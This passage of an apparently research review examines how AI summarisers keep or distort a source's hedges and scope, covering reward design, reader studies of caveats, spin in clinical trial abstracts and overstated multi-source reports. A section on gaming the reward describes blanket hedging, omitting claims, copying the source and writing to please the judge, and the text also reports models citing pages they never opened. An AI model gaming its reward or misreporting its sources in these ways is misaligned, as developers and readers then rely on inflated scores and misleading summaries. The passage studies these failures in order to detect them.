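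GPT-4o listed the claims in each conversation once, and the researchers stored the list. The model being trained wrote three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o split each note into claims. *Precision* is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and *recall* is the share of the conversation's claims that appear in the note. The reward was proportional to the F1 score, which combines the two. Training made notes that scored above the average of their group of three more probable and those below it less probable. On test conversations, precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69.

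The researchers did not score certainty. A developer who wants to could have a judge label each covered claim as preserved, inflated or deflated, and define the reward as

*R* = coverage − ½(inflated share) − ½(deflated share)

with every share taken over all the source's claims. Suppose a source makes five claims and the model writes three candidate summaries. A covers four claims without changing their certainty. B covers all five but inflates three, and C covers all five but deflates two.

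| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflated share | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deflated share | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *R*, penalising both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Penalising inflation only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Full penalty for both | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| F1 with a strict judge | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

If the reward penalises only inflation, C ranks first with a perfect score even though it misreports two claims. The three rewards then average 0.83. A, the only fully faithful summary, scores below that average, so the update makes it less probable.

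Penalising both directions at half weight removes C's advantage but leaves it level with A, because a distorted claim still earns half a point and an omitted one earns nothing. If the penalty weight is *w* and the model distorts a claim with probability *q*, including that claim changes the expected reward by (1 − *wq*)/5. At *w* = ½ this is always positive, so the model gains by including even a claim it is certain to distort. At *w* = 2 it gains only if it is more likely than not to get the claim right. Readers are probably better off without a claim than with a distorted one, which argues for a weight of at least 1.

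A higher weight also makes the ranking less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. At half weight, one false alarm lowers A to 0.7, the same score as B, but at full weight A still scores 0.6 to B's 0.4. However, a higher weight will also make the model leave out more. In a test on image captions, *ClaimDiff-RL* raised the penalties for severe errors, and invented details fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per image while missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92.

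Judging by the F1 row, Jhaveri and colleagues' method might already penalise both kinds of shift. Inflation lowers precision, because a hedged source does not support a firm claim. Deflation lowers recall, because a summary that says only "may reduce" does not fully convey a source that says "reduced". The method penalises both only if the stored list keeps every hedge and the judge applies the rule strictly in both directions. A developer can test whether it does on a few dozen edited sentences before building a more complicated reward.

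The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained on 10,000 images with eight captions for each. A single pass at that scale would need 800,000 calls to the judge, assuming five claims per source and the two comparisons per claim that Belem and colleagues' judge makes. Storing the source claims, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, saves only part of this computation.

### How a model could game the reward

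Reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developer did not want. Blanket hedging is the most obvious danger, since a model that adds "may" to everything will never inflate a claim. A penalty for deflation discourages this only if the judge detects deflation reliably. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite statement. For a summariser, a hedge would similarly be an error when the source has none. The developer should check for blanket hedging by testing the model on firmly stated findings. The firm negatives in the benchmark by Du and colleagues would also be useful for this test, since a model that hedges everything would often turn "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia is unlikely".

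A model can also avoid errors by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* compared its claim-level reward with a judge that gave each caption a single score for overall quality. Under the single score, captions quickly became shorter and contained fewer invented details, but omitted more facts. On a separate captioning test, training with the single score and no reference caption lowered the average result from 69.5 to 65.8, whereas one version of the claim-level reward raised it to 71.5. To detect this problem in a summariser, the developer should track length and the coverage of hedged claims throughout training. The judge needs a fixed list of source claims to measure coverage. When *ClaimDiff-RL* removed the reference caption, its judge found 0.44 missing facts per image instead of 0.80 in the same captions.

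Copying the source word for word would earn a perfect 1.0 in the worked example. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents, had a similar problem because its reward for preserving information favoured long summaries. It subtracts λ|*S*|/*L* from the reward, where |*S*| is the summary's length, *L* is the maximum length and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For a science summariser, this length penalty applies to every qualifier. With λ = 0.5 and a maximum of 100 words, each word subtracts 0.005 from the score. In the example with five claims, avoiding one distortion at half weight adds 0.1, so the model gains by keeping any qualifier shorter than 20 words. If the source has 20 claims, avoiding a distortion adds only 0.025, which equals the penalty for five words. The model would therefore score higher without "Among night-shift nurses over four weeks", which has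 six. A fixed word limit is safer because words below the limit carry no penalty. The developer can then check for copying by measuring the longest run of words each summary shares with its source, while allowing short matches such as "was associated with".

The last danger is that the model learns to write whatever raises the judge's score. In their study of defensive writing, Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash review paragraphs that other models had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They then removed only the qualifications that the original text did not support. On a ten-point scale, the overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 and the soundness scores by 1.12. When two annotators checked 60 of these qualifications against the full papers, they agreed that 36 added nothing new for a careful reader. Some of the fall may reflect lost content, since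 removing more words lowered the scores further. Even so, a summariser trained on these scores would probably learn to add qualifications that its source doesn't contain. Liao and colleagues warn against using AI review scores for training unless someone checks the qualifications against the evidence.

A panel of people and a second judge, from a different developer and not used in training, should also check the model's summaries. Jhaveri and colleagues did this partly, using GPT-5 to compare the old and new notes, but GPT-5 comes from the same developer as their training judge, GPT-4o. On conversations outside the training data, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.91 by the training judge's scores. GPT-5 picked the old and new notes about equally often for factuality, though it picked the new ones more often for completeness. When the training judge's scores improve and the outside judge's do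 not, the model's developer should read the summaries before training further.

### Training a model to express its own confidence

Far more research has gone into training models to express their own confidence than to preserve a source's hedges. *Linguistic calibration* (Band and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to word its answers so that readers can make well-calibrated forecasts from them. *Reward calibration* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) aims to correct reward models that favour confident-sounding answers. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a related aim. It asks a model each quiz question six times and uses the accuracy and consistency of its answers to judge whether the model knows the subject. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with a score from −2 to +2 for this state of knowledge.

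None of these rewards depends on how certain a source was, and a reward for calibration can even favour dropping a hedge. Suppose a paper says that a drug "may" reduce pain, and the model estimates a 95% probability that it does. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. If the model's estimate is right, stating 95% gives an expected penalty of 0.0475. If readers take "may" to mean 50%, writing "may" gives 0.25. Training on this score would therefore push the model towards a firm statement. That is reasonable when someone asks whether the drug works, but it misreports the paper.

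Models also don't attach a fixed level of confidence to their own hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* estimated the average confidence behind each phrase a model used, then tested the estimates on other questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates for GPT-5 were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from different datasets. If a summariser replaced its source's "likely" with its own hedge, the meaning of that hedge would shift from task to task.

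*UR²-MLLM* (2026) falls between the two aims. It trains a model to write radiology reports, partly by having it find the areas of an X-ray about which the radiologist expressed doubt. The training labels therefore reflect another person's uncertainty. But the model works from the image, so it learns when to express doubt, whereas a summariser has to report doubt already expressed in the source text.

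Developers' published rules for their models also emphasise the model's own confidence. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its knowledge, and ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. These rules suit answers to questions, but in a summary they could lead a model to adjust the authors' claims to fit its own beliefs.

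A model can follow such rules and still be faithful if it first reports the claim unchanged and then adds any doubt of its own in a separate sentence. Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful, and argue that preference data should distinguish reporting a source from responding to it. When they used a prompt without that distinction, instructing models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, the share of faithful summaries by Google's Gemma-3 12B on safety and social topics fell by 26 percentage points, because the model had often been faithful by restating the claim and adding a separate disclaimer. Training pairs for a science summariser should therefore accept a separate, clearly labelled comment and reject only changes to the claim itself.

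## What caveats cost in readability and what readers prefer

In experiments with news stories, caveats have not measurably confused readers or put them off, although science writers often fear they will. This strengthens the case for keeping them. Hedges inside a claim do lower trust somewhat, though, and cautious wording often doesn't stop readers from believing more than the study showed.

### Interest and ease of reading

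For *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues gave members of the public nine short stories adapted from university press releases. Each person read three with no caveat, three with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and three with the general caveat followed by a specific reason for doubt. In a story about testosterone and empathy, the reason was that the test was simple and missed other parts of "mind reading".

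Separate groups of 81 to 99 people rated the stories from 0 to 100 on different questions. The table shows how each caveat changed the ratings. The effect size *d* is the difference divided by the spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Rating | General caveat | General and specific caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How confident the researchers were | −13.6 (*d* = 0.90) | −18.9 (*d* = 1.18) |
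| How cautious the researchers were | +13.0 (*d* = 0.72) | +17.4 (*d* = 0.83) |
| How interesting the story was | −0.1 (*d* = 0.01) | +0.4 (*d* = 0.03) |
| How easy the story was to understand | −1.5 (*d* = 0.15) | −1.9 (*d* = 0.20) |

Only the changes in confidence and caution are statistically significant. The standard error for interest is about 2 points, so the experiment could have missed a loss of up to 4 points. In a later experiment with complete press releases, an appealing topic raised interest by 10 points, while a caveat changed it by 0.2. Caveats do not seem to reduce news coverage of press releases either, as Sumner and colleagues found.

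The evidence on comprehension is weaker because readers rated their own understanding. They remembered the stories about equally well with and without caveats, but the memory questions did not test whether they understood the caveats.

Readers also responded to caveats that made no sense. In another experiment, Bott and colleagues wrote "One caveat to the findings" and followed it with an irrelevant fact about a brain region. This made the researchers seem 6 points less confident, but introducing the same fact as "an exciting development" did not. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. But the result suggests that an empty caveat can make a sound finding look doubtful.

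### Trust and sharing

Hedges within a claim seem to put readers off more than separate caveats do. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, had ChatGPT write two versions of each of ten social media posts about research, one certain and one uncertain. Each of the 292 participants read five certain and five uncertain posts. They trusted the uncertain ones less (*d* = 0.39), were less willing to share them (*d* = 0.22) and expected their followers to find them less interesting (*d* = 0.21).

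However, these versions differed greatly in how certain they sounded. One original post reported that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and in the uncertain version, a study suggests that it "might potentially enhance" absorption. The experiment had no plainly worded version for comparison, so it can't show whether readers disliked the double hedge or were impressed by the overstatement.

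Stavrova and colleagues also analysed 2.2 million tweets about research. Tweets that a classifier rated one standard deviation more uncertain than the same account's average got about 4% fewer retweets. However, the classifier's scores correlated at only 0.42 with human ratings, even though the researchers tested it on tweets from the two extremes of its scale.

Peters and colleagues tested milder wording and found smaller effects. On a five-point scale, people and models together rated hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible than generics, but rated past-tense conclusions 0.05 points more credible. The kind of hedge seems to matter too. When asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests", 16% the past tense, 12% "might" and 6% a generic.

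Numerical ranges may reduce trust less than hedge words do. Stavrova and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when writers expressed it in words instead of ranges. Scientists who admitted uncertainty seemed less competent but more honest.

Readers should trust a tentative finding less than a firm one, so a loss of trust is not always bad. None of these experiments tested whether hedges help readers tell the two apart. *LLM or Human?* (2026) examines trust in human-written, model-written and model-edited abstracts, but it can't settle the question because these abstracts differ in much more than their hedges.

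### What readers believe about cause

A reader can notice that researchers are cautious and still believe the claim. Bott and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. The experiments on caveats measured how confident the researchers seemed, not what readers believed afterwards.

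In *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017) measured belief more directly. In four experiments, people rated or ranked headlines by how much one thing caused another. They rated "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, then "can make" and "can increase", and finally "might cause", "linked" and "associated with", which they didn't consistently distinguish from one another.

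Exaggeration therefore appears less common on scales that treat this lowest group as one level. Fradera (2017) reports that a reanalysis of the first Cardiff study found exaggeration in only a fifth of articles when it counted changes readers were likely to notice.

Even careful correlational wording can suggest a cause. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, used invented words so that people could not rely on background knowledge. They showed people statements such as "Themaglin is associated with a higher risk of Pneuben" and asked which caused the other. Between 82% and 94% of answers to such statements named the first item as the cause.

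That question forced people to choose a direction, so Gershman and Ullman ran another study that added the option that a third factor was responsible. For statements about risk or probability, people still most often chose the first thing as the cause. For a plain "X is associated with Y", 47% chose a causal answer. The invented words may have increased these rates, because nobody can think of another explanation for a link between Themaglin and Pneuben, whereas some readers would think of smoking if the link were between coffee and heart disease.

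An explicit explanation helps more reliably. *Correcting Statistical Misinformation About Scientific Findings in the Media* (2022) reports an experiment on correlational evidence that the media had presented as causal. People who received a correction made fewer causal inferences than those who did not, regardless of how much they trusted science.

A summariser can copy "was associated with" from a paper and still leave many lay readers believing that one thing caused the other. This is a reason to add a short explanation of what else could account for the result, if the source gives one.

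### One summary for laypeople, scientists and models

Scope is a similar problem, because some readers interpret the same sentence more broadly than others do. Peters and colleagues measured the gaps between specialists, laypeople and models on five-point scales. The next table gives each group's difference from laypeople. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the published coefficients, of how much the past tense narrowed each group's reading.

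| Group | Breadth of a generic | Credibility of a generic | Effect of the past tense on breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | about −0.5 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | about −0.7 |
| Laypeople | 0 | 0 | about −0.2 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | about 0 |

The past tense worked best on specialists, who needed it least. It is still worth keeping for fidelity, but writers can't rely on it to show patients that a result came from a particular group of people. Naming the group in the sentence should be clearer, although Peters and colleagues did not test this. They also showed people single sentences without context, and a full summary might lead readers to interpret the result more narrowly.

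The models' broad readings matter when a model works from an existing summary, for example to answer a question or write a shorter version. A model that treats "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as nearly universal is unlikely to restore a limit that the summary left out. ChatGPT-5's preferences could add to the problem. It chose the generic as the best way to report a finding in 52% of its answers, and in one of them it wrote that "might" can "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" in 56% of its answers, much as people did, so not all models favor generics.

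### What makes model-written text hard to read

Hedges do little to make model-written summaries harder to read. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models summarise about 35,600 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine, and compared these summaries with one-line summaries by researchers. They used seven readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text. The researchers' summaries averaged grade 15.3 and the original abstracts 16.2, while the models' averages ranged from 18.1 to 23.8. The models wrote longer sentences, and Lyu and Ke suspect the models also used too much jargon.

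The Flesch-Kincaid formula shows how little a hedge adds:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A sentence with 20 words and 32 syllables has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.1. Changing its verb from "reduces" to "may reduce" adds a word but no syllables, so the average word gets shorter and the grade falls to 10.6. The hedged sentence scores as slightly easier, though no reader would notice the difference. A developer who wants readable summaries should shorten sentences and explain technical terms before cutting hedges.

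Readers like simpler text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, GPT-4o-mini simplified summaries of computer science papers, and readers from other technical fields compared them with the originals. They found the model's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and simpler in 70. They had no preference on naturalness in 42.

Computer science experts then edited the model's versions, using the readers' notes on difficult passages. They were told to keep necessary technical terms and preserve the strength and scope of each claim. They finished 47 summaries, and both versions were scored against the original using automatic metrics.

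| Metric | Unedited model version | Expert-edited version |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared wording, 0 to 1) | 0.949 | 0.349 |
| BERTScore | 0.991 | 0.903 |
| SARI (edits, 0 to 100) | 46.8 | 33.7 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade (lower is easier) | 12.1 | 13.0 |

Every metric scored the model's unedited versions above the experts' edits, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. BLEU and BERTScore reward similarity to the source, and the experts had reworded more of it. SARI normally compares a simplification with versions that people wrote, but the researchers ran it without any, so it did not reward keeping the right words. The Flesch-Kincaid formula penalises long words, and the experts had restored some of these, such as "computational lexicon" where the model had written "computer-based dictionary".

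One edit also corrected the strength of a claim. The original said a dictionary was "not suitable" for generating sentences directly. The model changed this to "not easy to use", which suggests it could be done with effort, and the expert corrected this to "not directly suitable". A correction this small hardly affects any of the four scores.

The BLEU score of 0.949 is puzzling because it implies that the model copied most of the source almost word for word. That is hard to reconcile with readers' clear preference for its versions, or with the heavy rewording in some published examples. The comparison also lacks the most useful test. Readers never rated the expert-edited versions, so it can't show whether they would have accepted the more precise wording.

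### When a model hedges too much

Liao and colleagues found the opposite fault in their revision tests. They counted *ungrounded qualifications*, which have no basis in the material the model had. These included statements that the results did not show something, doubts the source never raised, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings".

The original paragraphs that analysed results contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. When the prompt asked for a version that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra's rewrites contained 1.30, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra also added the most when it wrote discussion paragraphs from a list of methods and results, although that prompt didn't mention review. A model that writes summaries from extracted facts could also add ungrounded qualifications.

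Some of Astra's caution was justified. Two PhD students checked its treatment of 58 claims against the full papers. Both judged that all 20 of its changes to overstated or contradicted claims were warranted, and that all four of its changes to well-supported claims were unnecessary. In one of those four cases, the paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more, but Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

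Four other PhD students read 20 paragraphs, each in one of two versions by Astra. Astra wrote one version when asked to polish the text and the other when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. On seven-point scales, the students rated the reviewer-focused version lower for ease of reading (5.05 against 5.75) and higher for effort (3.60 against 2.55). The authors also seemed less certain in that version (3.38 against 4.35 on a five-point scale). The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to reveal a difference.

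This is weak evidence about hedging itself, because there were only four readers and the versions differed in more than their caveats. It does suggest a problem with using model judges to test readability. Two AI reviewers scored Astra's reviewer-oriented versions 1.2 points higher overall on a ten-point scale, but the students found such versions harder to read.

Blanket hedging also hides which claims are well supported. Suppose a paper makes six firm claims and four tentative ones. A faithful summary uses "may" only for the four tentative claims. If a model also adds it to three of the firm claims, readers see seven hedged claims and can't tell which three are well supported. If it adds "may" to all ten, the word no longer separates the tentative claims from the firm ones, and readers who have learned to ignore it will also ignore it on the four claims where it matters.

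### One finding in three versions

Bott and colleagues quote a 2011 press release describing consistent evidence that people with high levels of vitamin D get less bowel cancer. The release added that scientists did not yet fully understand the link between vitamin D and cancer, and that people with high levels might simply be healthier in general. A summary for a lay reader could treat these caveats in three ways.

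| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No caveats | Bowel cancer is consistently less common among people with high levels of vitamin D. | 14 |
| Every caveat | Scientists do not yet fully understand how a person's vitamin D level relates to their risk of cancer. Bowel cancer is consistently less common among people with high levels of vitamin D. However, researchers still have to find out whether the vitamin itself prevents the disease or whether people with high levels are healthier in general. | 56 |
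| Only the caveat that would change a decision | Bowel cancer is consistently less common among people with high levels of vitamin D, but scientists don't know whether the vitamin prevents it or these people are just healthier in general. | 31 |

The 14-word version makes no false statement and reports only a correlation. But Gershman and Ullman's results suggest that many people would read it to mean that vitamin D prevents bowel cancer, and some might start taking supplements.

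In the 56-word version, the information readers need to avoid this mistake doesn't appear until the last sentence. Someone who reads only the first sentence learns that scientists are unsure about something, but not what they found.

Readers of the 31-word version can conclude that the link is real but that taking vitamin D might still do nothing. This version omits the remark about cancer in general, which is a separate claim, so it loses only some coverage.

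A writer can choose which caveats to keep by deleting each one and asking whether a reader might then act differently. The possibility that people with high levels are healthier passes this test. "More research is needed" usually fails, because it is true of almost every study. In the dulaglutide trial, the side effects and the lack of any effect on BMI would both pass. The answer depends on the reader, since a scientist planning the next trial would want all the caveats.

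Nobody seems to have tested whether a specific caveat works as well alone. In the experiments by Bott and colleagues, the specific caveat always followed a general one, and the general one accounted for most of the drop in how confident the researchers seemed. But Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* warns that stock phrases such as "a single study showed" can still make a result sound too certain. An experiment with the three vitamin D versions could settle this by asking readers what they believe about supplements and whether they would take them.

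### How much choice to give the user

A developer could let users choose how firm or cautious a summary should sound. The best argument for this is that no single default will suit every reader. An epidemiologist knows that a correlation may have other explanations and might reasonably prefer the 14-word version, while someone deciding about treatment may want every limitation. The people Peters and colleagues surveyed also disagreed about wording, and some found even the popular "this study suggests" subjective or took it as a sign of a weaker effect.

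One reason for a minimum standard is that users can't see what a summary leaves out. Someone who asks for a firmer summary may expect shorter sentences and fewer uses of "may", without realising that the summary will also omit the other explanation for the result. Summaries also reach people who didn't choose how firm they should be. In the experiment by Stavrova and colleagues, people were more willing to share the more certain posts, so the firmest version of a summary may spread furthest.

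A minimum standard restricts expert users, and the developer will sometimes be wrong about which caveats matter. But the burden is small. In the vitamin D example, the standard adds 17 words, and the experiments by Bott and colleagues give no reason to expect that a caveat of that length would noticeably reduce readers' interest.

The setting could control the summary's length, its technical detail, the number of general caveats and the choice between equivalent hedges. It should not change an association into a cause, drop the group of people a finding applies to, or remove a harm or alternative explanation that could change a decision. A user who asks for more caution should get more of the source's own caveats, but no new doubts about its firm results. For the vitamin D finding, the firmest setting would produce the 31-word version and the most cautious setting the 56-word one.

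## When the source overstates or the sources disagree

Keeping a source's hedges and scope protects readers only if the authors chose them well. Some papers claim more than their data support, and a summary that copies such a claim exactly will pass a fidelity test but still mislead readers. When a summary draws on papers that disagree, the model has no single level of certainty to copy.

### Spin in reports of clinical trials

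Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers normally choose a *primary outcome*, the measurement by which they will judge the treatment. If the difference on that outcome is not statistically significant, they may still write the paper so that the treatment looks successful, which is a form of *spin*. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) defines spin in such trials as any reporting strategy, whatever the motive, that highlights a benefit despite the nonsignificant result or distracts readers from that result. *“Spin” in wound care research* notes that Boutron's group allowed for ignorance and unconscious bias as well as deceit.

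Boutron's group searched 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a nonsignificant primary outcome. The abstract's conclusions contained spin in 58% of these and the main text's conclusions in 50%. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* lists the forms of spin that the group identified. Some authors claim that two treatments work equally well because the difference between them was not significant. Others stress a secondary outcome that was significant, or report that treated patients improved without comparing them with the control group.

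More recent rates are similar. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* found spin in 35 of 66 trials with nonsignificant outcomes (53%). In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a language model flagged spin in 45% of 663 abstracts. In a test on abstracts already known to have or lack spin, the model had caught every case of spin and wrongly flagged 9% of those without it, so the rate corrected for these false positives is about 39%.

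*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints one spun abstract beside a corrected version. The trial compared "treatment A" with "comparator B" in 400 postmenopausal patients with advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio for progression, which compares how fast the disease advanced in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14. The data were compatible with a rate of progression from 26% lower to 14% higher on treatment A. The spun abstract's conclusion was that A was "at least as effective" as B. But failing to find a difference does not show that two treatments are equal. To show that A is no worse, researchers must decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable and then rule out anything worse than that, and the abstract gives no such limit.

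The corrected version changes the conclusion to "not more effective". It also adds the death rates and a further outcome, which no summariser could have supplied from the original abstract alone.

### How much spin sways models

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) reports an experiment using abstracts from cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. The researchers rewrote each abstract without its spin, then asked 300 clinicians to read one abstract each and rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Ratings were 0.71 points higher for the abstracts with spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

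Yun and colleagues asked 22 models the same question about 30 matched pairs of these abstracts, with the treatments' names hidden. The models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun versions, and spin raised every model's ratings more than it raised the clinicians'. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models.

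Many of the models could detect the spin that influenced them. When Yun and colleagues asked the models whether an abstract contained spin, average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Spin still influenced even the models that scored above 80% more than it influenced the clinicians. Du and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising hedges and keeping them.

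Clinicians are a high standard of comparison for a tool that serves the public. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (Boutron et al., 2019) tested patients and caregivers, who rated benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher when the story contained spin. The texts were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the models seem to have responded to spin more like lay readers than like doctors.

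Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from these plain-language summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5, 3.6 and 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. No lay readers took part, and the gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which wrote the summary.

This carry-over is consistent with source fidelity, because the two abstracts in a pair state different conclusions and faithful summaries of them should differ too. A developer who wants summaries without the spin therefore has to ask for that in addition to fidelity, and measure it separately.

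Yun and colleagues tried three ways of reducing spin's effect on ratings. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier verdict, or asked it in a single prompt to look for spin and then rate the treatment. They repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the unspun versions. The table shows the average difference in benefit ratings between spun and unspun abstracts.

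| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs, edited by experts | 150 other pairs, edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rating, with the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Rating, with the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | some reduction, but less than for the cancer pairs |

Looking for spin first removed about two-thirds of the effect on the cancer pairs. It helped less on the larger set, where the models' own labels did not help, probably in part because the models detected spin with only 60% accuracy. The larger set is weaker evidence either way, because GPT-4o may have left some spin in its "unspun" versions, which would make the original gap look smaller and correct answers look wrong. Also, no clinicians rated those abstracts.

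Part of the improvement may come from general scepticism. In one published example, GPT-4o Mini rated a treatment 7 based on the spun abstract and 3 based on the unspun one. After looking for spin, it gave 4 and 2, so it lowered its rating for the unspun abstract too. All these prompts changed ratings, but Yun and colleagues did not test whether they also change the summaries a model writes.

### What a model misses when it reads only the abstract

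Copyright and paywalls often leave a model with only a paper's abstract. That may make its summaries too confident, since Thelwall found that abstracts outside the humanities and social sciences tend to state the main result more strongly than discussions do. His ratings came from a language model and cover only 42% of the sampled articles (14,149), partly because many papers lack a separate discussion or conclusions section. The strongest statement was sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusions, so giving a model only the conclusions section along with the abstract may not make its summaries any more cautious.

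Thelwall did not check the ratings against human readers, arguing that what matters is how a model interprets the text. That is reasonable for his question, but the model gave all three ratings in one answer after reading the whole article, and he did not have it write summaries. The study shows that a model can detect a difference between sections, but how much that difference changes a summary is still unknown.

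The spin figures from human coders show a similar pattern, though the gap is small. In Boutron's sample of 72 trials, 68% of abstracts contained spin somewhere, compared with 61% of main texts. Access to the full paper therefore does not remove spin, but it provides the evidence needed to notice it, such as an outcome that the abstract omits.

Using more of the source text also has drawbacks. *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) compared lay summaries written from abstracts with those written from whole articles, using two models of about a billion parameters each. The abstract-based summaries had higher overall scores, and fine-tuning on abstracts was 4.7 times faster. But the overall score averaged 11 measures of readability, similarity and factual consistency, none of which measures certainty. After fine-tuning, one of the two models scored better with the full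 text on two of the three consistency measures. Very small models may also handle articles averaging 9,000 to 14,000 tokens poorly, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

A compromise would be to give the model the abstract, the results for the primary outcome and the discussion of limitations. This is much shorter than the full article and includes the parts most likely to reveal an overstated conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects the certainty of the model's claims.

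### Mixed evidence presented as settled

A tool that writes one report from many documents has to estimate how strong the combined evidence is. Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore, a five-step measure, to check that estimate.

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, with their hedges and limits.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches every cited document for supporting evidence. A second searches the same documents for anything that qualifies, limits or contradicts it.
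3. The system lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost.
4. It files each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favours.
5. A judge model compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

One report concluded that building images from discrete tokens "appears more promising" than a rival technique. A search for supporting evidence turned up a comparison in which people preferred images from Emu3, a token-based system, to those from a rival, SDXL. A search for contrary evidence turned up an automatic test in the same paper on which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL. A checker that stopped at the first result would have passed the claim. Hedging with "appears" was not enough, because the report left out the conditions on which the answer depended.

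Singha Roy and colleagues noticed such overstatement especially in answers to questions about which of two approaches was better, perhaps because those questions push the model to choose one.

The scores are approximate. Two people rated 73 claims, giving the same score 58% of the time and scores within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge agreed with the first rater about as well. But the first rater confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge had scored 3 or higher (materially overstated), so the true rates may be lower than the published ones.

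Singha Roy and colleagues also tested two remedies on two models. They gave the models the full text of the documents the models had cited, instructed them to match each claim to its evidence, or did both. The next table shows the share of claims that scored at least 3.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
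| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy helped a little alone, and together they more than halved the rate. With web search, both models had not opened most of the pages they cited (98% in Sonnet's case). The remedies probably worked better together because an instruction to respect the evidence achieves little if the model has seen only a search snippet.

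One report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones originally recommended "soft" protection of earlier knowledge and ruled out freezing it permanently, although the sources contained evidence that freezing also works. With both remedies, the model still recommended protecting earlier knowledge but listed freezing as one way to do it, and the score fell from 4 to 1.

The score penalises only overstatement, so a model could lower it by hedging everything.

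### A grading procedure that was too cautious

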